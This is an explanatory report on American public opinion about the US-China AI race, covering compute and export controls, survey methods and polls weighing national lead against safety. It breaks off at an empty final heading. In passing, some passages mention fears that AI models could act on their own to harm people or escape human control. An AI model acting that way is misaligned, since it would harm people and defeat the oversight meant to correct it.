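# Public awareness of US-China competition in AI and its effect on policy

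## The rivalry and how opinion about it is measured

The United States and China are far ahead of all other countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military power. Politicians, executives and journalists often call this competition a race, as President Trump did when he presented a national AI Action Plan in July 2025.

People disagree about whether the public has any influence on this contest. Some think Americans want their country to win and their leaders are doing what voters ask. Others think most people would give up some or all of the lead in exchange for safer AI. A third group thinks people pay so little attention to the subject that leaders can invoke the race or ignore it without political consequences. All three views rely heavily on opinion surveys, which are easy to misread on this subject.

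### What the two countries compete over

The best-known part of the contest is over models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek. Researchers in both countries estimate that American models are roughly six months ahead, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* (November 2026).

The gap is much wider in the computing power, or "compute", that AI models need. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world total. A single foundry in Taiwan makes most of the chips inside AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main alternative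 to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Military uses are harder to compare, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still at the research stage. In April 2026, Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian reported in *US, China race to build AI weapons as autonomous arms competition heats* that Pentagon officials thought their combat drone programme was behind China's, though it remained unclear which country was furthest ahead overall. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that Georgetown University researchers read thousands of the Chinese military's purchasing requests and found that it was testing AI for drone swarms, ship tracking and deepfakes.

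Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* pointed out in July 2025 that nobody has defined a finish line for the AI race. This makes polls hard to interpret, because people who say China is "ahead in AI" may be thinking of drones over Beijing, while those who disagree may be thinking of chatbots.

### Export controls

The US government tries to keep its lead in AI mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad. In October 2022 it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it also restricted chips that Nvidia had been selling that fell just under the original limits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, gave military uses of AI as the reason.

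The US has since both tightened and loosened its chip export controls. The Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the extension, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved licence applications for Nvidia's H200, a strong chip though not the newest, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. US officials approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data cited by Reuters. China has effectively blocked imports of the H200 to help its own chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will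 hit China’s AI industry hard*.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. Chinese companies had been legally renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia. The new rule requires a data centre to get a licence before it gives such companies access to computing power above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that renting supplied 24% of China's AI compute and smuggling another 22%, so nearly half bypassed the controls. A survey question about whether the government should "keep" its chip controls would have referred to different rules in December 2025 and December 2026.

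### Awareness, knowledge, attitude and salience

"Public opinion" here can mean awareness, knowledge, attitudes or salience. Awareness means having heard of the US-China competition in AI, even without knowing anything specific about it. Knowledge is the ability to answer factual questions about it correctly. An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as the belief that the United States ought to lead. Salience is how important people consider an issue relative to others, especially when they vote.

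A hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio has seen many headlines about an AI race with China, so her awareness is high. Asked which country has the more capable chatbots, she wrongly picks China because she remembers the fuss about DeepSeek. She calls American leadership in AI "extremely important", which is a strong attitude. But when the interviewer asks what will decide her vote, she talks about grocery prices and the cost of her mother's care, and doesn't mention AI. She would look like a supporter of the race if a pollster published only her answer about American leadership, and indifferent if the pollster published only her answer about voting.

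The salience of AI in general also differs from the salience of the contest with China. A voter can care a great deal about AI because of her job or her children's homework and never think about China. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. That is a big change in sentiment, but the question did not measure salience, since respondents did not have to rank AI against other problems, and it was not about China. To show that voters care about the race, a poll would need to list it alongside problems such as inflation and health care.

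### How a survey produces its numbers

Pollsters interview a small sample of people to represent the whole population, and how they find those people matters at least as much as how many they find.

In a probability-based panel, the pollster invites people at random. Pew mails letters to a random sample of home addresses and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday. Those who agree to join the panel answer periodic surveys, mostly online. For the June 2026 survey, which included questions about competition with China, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a response rate of 86%, or 3,488 of 4,069 people. That rate covers only people already on the panel. Of the people Pew originally approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these rates (0.12 × 0.74 ×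 0.40 × 0.86) gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

Opt-in samples recruit people through advertisements, reward websites and sign-up pages rather than selecting them at random. In 2021 Pew Research Center put the same questions to three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples and checked the answers against 28 benchmarks, most of them from government surveys. Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points for the panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples.

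Part of the difference comes from people who click through a survey for the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said they had received payments from a federal agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen percent failed at least one of four such questions. Bogus respondents tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, so opt-in polls that ask "Have you heard of...?" will tend to overstate awareness of almost anything.

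No sample matches the country exactly, so pollsters weight the answers. If adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of them counts double. Pew weights by age, education, race, region, party and turnout in the 2024 election, among other things. Weighting can correct only for the traits the pollster includes. In the 2021 comparison, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that politically engaged people are more likely to join a panel and stay in it. They presumably also read more news about China, so even a good panel may overstate awareness somewhat, and weighting by turnout would remove only part of the excess.

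The margin of error describes how far a result could be off merely because the pollster drew one random sample and not another. For a simple random sample it is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer, n is the number of people in the sample, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 respondents say the United States must stay ahead of China. Then p is 0.5, and p × (1 − p) / n is 0.25 / 1,000, or 0.00025. The square root is about 0.0158, and 1.96 times that is 0.031. The margin is about 3 points either way, so the true figure probably lies between 47% and 53%. If the pollster repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

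Weighting, subgroups and comparisons over time all make the real uncertainty larger. In exit polls, weighting and the sampling method together raise the margin for 1,000 people from 3 points to 4.5, according to ABC News' *Sampling Error*. A result for 200 people within a poll of 1,000 has a margin of 6.9 points, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from AAPOR, the American pollsters' professional association. When two polls are compared, both contribute error, so a change of less than about 4.4 points between two simple random samples of 1,000 could be chance.

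The formula does not apply to opt-in polls, since nobody knows what chance each person had of ending up in the sample. Some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same in print but depends on assumptions that AAPOR considers hard to check. The margin of error also doesn't cover bad questions or people who never respond. AAPOR holds that no one can measure the total error of a poll. Dominitz and Manski (2024) partly disagree and propose that pollsters report a "total margin of error", which would include the largest plausible error from all sources. Their concern is reasonable when 97% of the people first approached are missing from the sample. In the 2021 comparison, however, panels recruited this way were off by only 2.6 points on average, although that test covered facts such as employment and smoking, and there is no government record for checking opinions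 about China.

The answer options also affect the result. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 33% of respondents said they were not sure which country was more advanced. Respondents also rated how important it was for the United States to lead. The published results for that question have no "not sure" category, and the answers from "extremely" to "not at all" important add up to 99%. Many people therefore rated the importance of a lead without being able to say which country has it. Those two answers are compatible, but some of the ratings must reflect very weak opinions.

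A rating scale has a similar weakness. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that when RAND, an American research institute, asked 2,000 people to score the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, 37% chose 10. The second most common score was 5, chosen by 13%, and the scores do not show how many of those people had a moderate view and how many had none. RAND concluded that the public appears to regard winning the race as a top national priority. However, the ratings do not show how people rank leadership against other goals, because a person can give both leadership and safety a 10.

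Trade-off questions reveal more about people's priorities than ratings do because they make people choose between two goods. One example is "Should the government require safety tests for powerful AI, even if China moves ahead as a result?" But respondents have to accept the premise that tests would let China move ahead, and whoever writes the question decides how large that setback sounds.

It also matters who pays for a poll. An AI company that wants light regulation benefits from a poll showing that people fear China, and a group that campaigns for a pause benefits from one showing that they fear AI. Either can get that result without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and publishing the convenient answers. RAND states that it began its survey independently and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and it publishes a list of its donors. Readers can at least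 check such a statement, and they should also look for the full questionnaire.

### From opinion to policy

If the public did want caution, governments could respond with restraint or coordination. Restraint means that one country limits or slows its own AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a form of restraint called "pacing", in which democracies would deliberately slow down, but only as far as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Coordination means that two or more countries act together, for example by setting up a hotline for American and Chinese officials to warn each other of AI accidents. Export controls are neither, because they slow down the other side.

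In the simplest account of how opinion might lead to any of these policies, people learn about the contest from the news and form a view. Some of them vote on it, or officials expect them to, and the officials act accordingly. Any of these steps can fail. Carol, for example, has a strong view of American leadership, but her congressman would not learn of it from her vote.

Political and industry leaders can also influence public opinion. On a subject they know little about, people often adopt the position of a politician, expert or executive they trust. Political scientists call this signal an elite cue. Axios observed in 2025 that the "beat China" message came largely from the AI industry, which had direct access to the White House. If people took their views from that message, a poll in which they agree with the government is a measure of how well the message spread and provides little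 evidence that the government responded to public opinion.

Timing can also mislead, because a policy can follow a surge of public attention without being caused by it. The chip rule of November 2026 came within days of a widely reported scandal at Nvidia, but officials had probably been working on it for some time, since it sets a numerical threshold and singles out five countries for extra licences. To credit public attention with a policy, one would want to know what officials were already planning before that attention began.

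## The view that the public wants to win the race

The US government's official aim is to lead the world in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that it must win, as it won the space race. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the aim as supremacy over China in particular. Some observers think most voters want the same thing, and a good deal of polling supports them.

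### The reasons for wanting to lead

According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem", roughly its companies, chips, models and customers, will set the standards everyone else has to follow and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said at the plan's release that the United States had to win to remain the leading economic and military power (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025).

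The plan also promises things that people with no interest in geopolitics would want, such as new medicines, well-paid jobs building data centres and a higher standard of living. These are weaker reasons for wanting to be first. A drug discovered with AI in Shanghai could also cure people in Ohio, but military power is relative, so the US can lead only if China is behind. The case for winning, rather than just having good AI, therefore depends mostly on security and on the profits from selling the technology.

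Distrust of China strengthens the security argument. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling organisation, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement between the two countries to limit AI. The figure was 82% among Republicans and 66% among Democrats. If both countries kept to such an agreement, neither would need to be ahead to be safe, but someone who thinks China would cheat will probably see a lead as the only protection.

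People who hold this view also expect voters to punish a government that gives the lead away. In September 2026, Trump appealed to the fear of losing when he said the country would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win (CBS News, *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026*, 2026). There is a precedent in trade. In *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sagatelova and Guha (2026) argue that Republicans damaged Democrats for years by blaming them for factories that closed after China joined the World Trade Organization. Both parties had supported China's entry, but the Democrats got a reputation for weakness on China that they still have.

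The size of that disadvantage is uncertain. In Third Way's poll of 1,000 registered voters in May 2026, Republicans had a 4-point lead on managing relations with China. The margin of error for that lead is nearly 6 points, so it could be chance. Democrats were ahead by 9 points on diplomacy and 6 on tariffs. The memo reports no question about AI, and no election has shown what happens to a president who loses the lead in AI, since the United States still has it. The prediction is still plausible, because voters may take little interest in the lead while the country has it and become angry if it is lost.

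### What RAND found

The best direct evidence that the public shares the government's aim is RAND's survey of 2,000 Americans. RAND conducted the survey in spring 2025, before the Action Plan came out, so respondents can't have been repeating the plan, although they may have heard similar views from politicians and executives.

RAND asked respondents to rate how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 (critical to the national interest). 37% chose 10, about 57% gave a score of at least 8, 72% gave at least 6, and 15% gave a score below 5. Men gave higher scores than women, older people gave higher scores than younger ones, and people with no education beyond high school gave lower scores than those with more education.

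The survey also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, again on a scale from 0 to 10. The results were nearly identical, with 38% choosing 10 and 72% choosing at least 6.

TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, reported a similar figure in its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), in which 69% of 1,978 registered voters said they would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the race on AI. The question calls China an adversary and presupposes a race, and the same poll reports 75% support for a single national AI policy, which the industry has lobbied for. The poll adds little to RAND's result, which came from more neutral questions and a sponsor with less at stake.

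### Where the worry about China comes from

Answers to RAND's two questions, one about wanting America to lead in AI and the other about not wanting China to lead, were related to people's familiarity with AI in different ways. The questions may therefore measure different attitudes, even though they sound similar.

RAND asked respondents to rate how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and age group, it found that those more familiar with AI placed more importance on American leadership but were not significantly more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

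Based on RAND's results, a 45-year-old woman with a college degree who uses ChatGPT every day at work will tend to care more about America leading in AI than a woman of the same age and education who has barely tried it. But the two will be about equally worried about China leading.

RAND concludes that many Americans want the US to lead in AI because of the opportunities it offers, but worry about China leading because they see China more broadly as a competitor. If so, a person could dislike the idea of China being ahead in AI without knowing anything about AI, and might feel the same about shipbuilding or Moon landings. News about relations with China would then affect that person's worry more than news about AI would.

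RAND's interpretation is reasonable but goes somewhat beyond the data. People rated their own familiarity, and those who are enthusiastic about AI may both use it more and care more about leading in it, without either causing the other. RAND's chart also shows a slight upward slope for worry about China. A statistically significant relationship can be close in size to one that isn't significant, so the contrast between worry about China and support for American leadership may be smaller than it looks. The contrast probably isn't an artefact of too many people choosing 10 on the China question, because just as many chose 10 on the question about American leadership.

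Americans' opinion of China has softened, so worry about Chinese AI should have eased a little if it follows that opinion. In 2023 more than a third of voters told Third Way that China was an enemy. By 2025 the share had fallen 7 points, and Sagatelova and Guha report that in 2026 it was still below the 2023 level. The largest group now calls China a competitor. In the 2026 poll, 69% wanted the government to work with China where the two countries share interests, more than double the share who gave a similar answer three years earlier.

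When asked about priorities for dealing with China, the same voters ranked jobs, supply chains and intellectual property theft highest, and military alliances in Asia and human rights lowest. They worried most about cyber-attacks and economic dependence. In Third Way's focus groups, people talked about power grids, banks and traffic lights. Americans who want to "beat China" in AI may well be thinking of their jobs or bank accounts rather than the global dominance the White House has in mind.

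YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a May survey of 1,068 adult citizens, found similarly mixed views. Just over half called China unfriendly or an enemy, but 35% wanted a closer relationship and only 15% a more distant one. Respondents were much less open to cooperation on AI. Only 10% said American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies, while 53% said they shouldn't and 36% weren't sure. By comparison, 39% supported sharing medical research.

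This may be better evidence for a competitive public than RAND's ratings. Many Americans apparently treat medicine as something from which both countries can gain and AI as something in which one country's gain is the other's loss. This difference also partly conflicts with RAND's conclusion that worry about Chinese AI has little to do with AI. People could have learned that AI is a strategic technology but little else about it, in which case their worry would be partly about AI even if it did not grow with familiarity.

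Americans do not seem to regard their lead in AI as safe. In the YouGov survey, 48% rated American AI research as better than average or the best in the world, and the same share said so of Chinese research, although 12% rated American research the best and only 6% rated Chinese research the best. Americans who think the two countries are close have more reason to want their own to move faster.

### Support for military AI

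A public that wanted to win the race would presumably also let its armed forces use AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this in a survey of 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and five other European countries. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. The uses included analysing satellite images for enemy supply routes, suggesting targets for air strikes, and a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

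People were fairly permissive. The system that kills without human intervention got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Support was generally higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe. An American who wants to win the race could point out that the Chinese public seems unlikely to hold its own military back, though it is doubtful how much public opinion would matter in a country without competitive elections.

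The researchers then estimated which attitudes went with support for military AI. The most important was a belief that AI benefits society. With other attitudes held constant, support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point on the 7-point scale of perceived benefits, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force.

People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some respondents may think their own country needs a dangerous technology if its rivals are going to have it. If this arms-race reasoning is common, frightening news about AI could increase support for competing. But the study can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that some people simply think AI is important and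 so give high scores for both its benefits and its risks.

Trust in China made no detectable difference to support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. If rivalry with China were the main reason people accept military AI, those who trust China least should have been the most supportive. In the United States, trust in the United States itself made a small difference. This result and the strong effect of perceived benefits are consistent with RAND's finding that people more familiar with AI tended to want America to lead. Support for an ambitious national AI programme seems to come more from confidence in the technology than from fear of China. Approving of military AI also isn't the same as wanting to win the race, since someone can want the army to have good satellite analysis without minding if China's is better.

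### Ahead of China, but slower

The most recent poll supporting this view is also the hardest to interpret. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, a few days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly urged the industry to slow down. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive, and had to do so faster than China. Yet they also wanted development to slow down, though very few wanted to stop it completely.

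Most respondents wanted to stay ahead of China even at a time when they were worried about AI. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* adds that many thought other countries could use AI in this way. Views did not closely follow age or party, so support for competing was not just a Republican position. People who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic.

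Wanting to develop AI faster than China but more slowly than now looks contradictory. If a majority of the sample gave each answer, some respondents must have given both. For example, if 60% wanted to outpace China and 55% wanted to slow down, at least 15% would have given both answers.

People who want both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China may be consistent. If American models are about six months ahead, as researchers in both countries estimate, American companies could slow down somewhat and still lead. Amodei holds roughly this position. He told CBS News that competition with China was the "toughest aspect" of the situation and that without it the industry could take much more time. The two wishes conflict only if slowing down would use up the lead, but people who rate the two countries as equal, as many in the YouGov survey appear to, cannot assume there is much of a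 lead. Respondents may also have answered each question without comparing their answers.

### What the ratings leave out

The main objection to all this polling is that respondents could call a goal important without giving anything up for it. Those who gave American leadership a 10 did not have to accept a higher electricity bill, a greater risk of losing a job or a less thoroughly tested model in return. Asking whether people would pay an extra $20 a month to keep America ahead would be more informative, but none of these surveys included a similar question.

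Even when people can call every goal for AI policy important, competing with China does not rate especially high. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, which asked how important several of these goals were. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Around half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which came last among the six goals in the article.

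The AP-NORC poll found much less enthusiasm than RAND did, and it is hard to say why. "World leader" may sound more attractive than "competing with China", and people may use a scale of numbers differently from a scale of words. The AP-NORC poll also came more than a year later, after a month of alarming news about AI.

Defenders of the view can reply that people may mean what they tell a pollster even when the answer requires no sacrifice. If people called everything important without thinking, their answers would not have varied with familiarity in RAND's survey, and they would not have treated medical research and AI research so differently when YouGov asked about them. This shows that the preference is real, but not how strong it is.

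People's use of Chinese technology suggests that the preference for winning the race is too weak to affect their everyday choices, even when the sacrifice would be as small as doing without an app. RAND points out that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok despite repeated warnings about national security. However, a single download has no noticeable effect on which country leads in AI, and people can use foreign products while still caring about domestic industry, as many Americans who drive Japanese cars do.

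A shared aim also doesn't imply agreement about how to pursue it. The Action Plan calls for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", but in the CBS News poll more people wanted the government to restrict AI development than to promote it. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. In 2025 RAND described the public and policy as "in sync", which was fair about the goal but not about the deregulation meant to achieve it. When pollsters make voters choose between caution and staying ahead of China, as in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most choose caution.

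## The view that the public prefers caution to the lead

Supporters of AI regulation accept that Americans like the idea of leading in AI, but think most Americans would risk the lead to get safer AI. Their evidence comes mainly from poll questions in which people weigh the lead against safety. Change Research, a polling firm, concludes from its surveys that voters want both, and that most choose safety when they have to pick one.

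Many of the people who make this argument work for advocacy groups. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American nonprofit, has commissioned polls on the subject since 2023. AIPI wants public oversight to prevent catastrophes caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which published *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), was founded in 2014 to steer technology away from large-scale risks. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Advocates of federal action on the right include Trump's ally Steve Bannon, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI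 firms not doing enough*.

Their opponents include President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. If most voters would accept that loss, these politicians cannot claim to speak for the public when they cite China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. Some people also reject the reasoning itself. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't see why Americans should settle for "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it", the Los Angeles Times reported. Self-interest is another reason for caution, because if an AI system could escape human control, the citizens of the first country to build it might be the first to suffer.

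### Questions that make voters choose

In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 Americans for AIPI about the argument that the United States should build the most powerful AI because otherwise China will. The poll put the argument in five questions, and a majority rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

The early poll that advocates cite most is AIPI's survey of 1,040 Americans, conducted in late June 2024 and shared with TIME. In it, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant holding back tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. People who fear China have good reason to choose that approach, so the 75% probably includes some who would never accept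 a Chinese lead.

A second question in the same poll mentioned China directly. Half of voters thought the United States should use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through "safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements". Only 23% wanted to build such a system as fast as possible to outpace China. But the cautious answer assumed that the US had an advantage and could make other countries comply, so choosing it didn't mean conceding anything to China. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters don't see stopping AI as an option but consider it risky to give the industry free rein. The consumer group Public Citizen went further in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), citing the poll as proof that Americans "overwhelmingly reject" competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

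Fox News got a more lopsided result on 12–15 December 2025, when it asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI. About 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the country, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox selects voters at random from a national voter file and has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together. Majorities in all groups preferred careful development, although men, Republicans and people over 65 were more likely than others to prefer rapid advancement.

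Those voters disagreed about who should regulate AI. In the same poll, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Some of the people who want caution would therefore leave regulation to the companies, so advocates of regulation can't count all 8 in 10 as supporters. In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 voters what regulation should achieve, offering a choice that did not mention China, and 80% put protecting the public interest first while 19% put promoting innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

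Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 whether they preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China, and a majority did. Republicans were less favourable than Democrats or independents, but more of them supported such rules than opposed them. In March 2025 the firm had asked 2,299 voters a milder version of the question, about rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and a majority again favoured the rules. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China down, so many of those who chose stricter rules must have cared about the competition too. That makes their choice more impressive than if they had been indifferent to it.

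Quinnipiac University surveyed American adults in September 2026, after several AI researchers and executives had publicly warned about the technology. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Quinnipiac University Poll, reports that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Asked what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down to allow that evaluation. Only 14% favoured the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's Arabic news report *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

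El Balad also reports that 81% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll thought safety should take priority over staying at the front of the race to innovate, and 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China. If both figures refer to the whole sample, at least half of the respondents held both views. Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which may help to explain the overlap, since a voter can want the United States to compete without wanting those executives to decide how fast it moves.

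Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said that 7 in 10 voters would rather support a candidate who favours safety limits on AI than one who wants to press ahead, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Real elections rarely offer that choice, because candidates usually differ on other issues too.

### Where competing with China ranks

The AP-NORC poll asked respondents to rate six goals for the government's AI policy, without forcing a choice between them, and competing with China came last. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability-based panel on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Keeping AI under human control was more than 30 points ahead of competing with China, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Competing with China also ranked below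 domestic goals such as minimising environmental harm and growing the economy, both of which got majorities.

Democrats and Republicans rated human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation similarly. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competing with countries like China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), the president's party, thought AI was developing too quickly.

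Pew Research Center (2026) found a similar party gap in June, when 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI. The parties therefore seem to disagree mostly about how much the contest with China matters. A Republican politician could support rules to keep AI under human control without offending many Republican voters, but would probably have more trouble defending a rule that visibly helped China.

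Differences by age are less consistent. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 worried more about the speed of AI than people over 60 did, and in Fox's December 2025 poll, younger voters were more likely to favour a slower pace. Yet in Fox's May poll, only 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest before innovation, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over. Young people may want AI to slow down but have little desire for the government to regulate it. In the December poll, younger voters preferred the industry to monitor its own creations. The subgroups are small, though, and the questions differ.

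### Whether the sponsors got the answer they wanted

AIPI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for the policies their polls show to be popular. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and other artists, also has a financial interest, because it wants AI companies to respect copyright. In March 2026 it commissioned a poll, which Jones (2026) describes in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Guardrails and copyright protection each had more support than the belief that America's lead over China in technology is important.

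The March poll is weak evidence about whether Americans would give up the lead, because it compared the popularity of separate statements and respondents did not have to choose between them. The campaign has also used worry about China to support its cause. In its 2025 poll of Trump voters, 80% feared that adversaries like China were exploiting American content to train AI, according to Mediaite's *Vast Majority of Trump Base Supports AI ‘Guardrail’ Regulation*.

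Comparing AIPI's results with those of news organisations is a better way to judge the effect of sponsorship. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,277 adults in September 2026 whether it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on 9–10 March whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" in AI.

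| Poll | Sponsor | More cautious answer | More competitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024, reported by TIME | Advocacy group | 50% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | News organisation | About 80% | About 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | News organisation | 43% | 33% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, reported by The Straits Times | News agency | 73% | 23% |

AIPI, an advocacy group, found about two cautious voters for every competitive one, a result in the middle of the range. Fox found four, Reuters/Ipsos about three and Napolitan fewer than one and a half. Gallup also found that 80% favoured keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Groups that campaign for caution evidently did not invent the public's preference for it, although news organisations can also write questions that favour one answer. "Careful" and "responsibly" are attractive words, and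 few people would say they wanted AI developed irresponsibly.

A poll's sponsor can still enlarge a majority by offering a weak alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, recruited through opt-in panels, in which 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. The standards specifically covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control, while the no-regulation option placed all responsibility for illegal activity on users. In the institute's own results, 57% wanted to ban data centres locally when the only other option was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the other option was a data centre with guardrails.

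A more serious problem is that voters can answer most of these questions without accepting a Chinese lead. Someone who prefers a careful approach may assume that America can be careful and stay ahead. Change Research and Napolitan News Service stated the possible loss more openly. Change Research still found a majority for stricter rules, but Napolitan found only a plurality, with 23% unsure. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll that September, Americans were split on slowing down if it meant potentially falling behind. It is safe to conclude that most Americans would accept slower development in exchange for safety, but much less certain that most would knowingly let China take the lead.

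Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the narrower result. In the Napolitan poll, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought limited regulation was the bigger risk, so Republicans were, if anything, slightly more cautious.

### An experiment in seven countries

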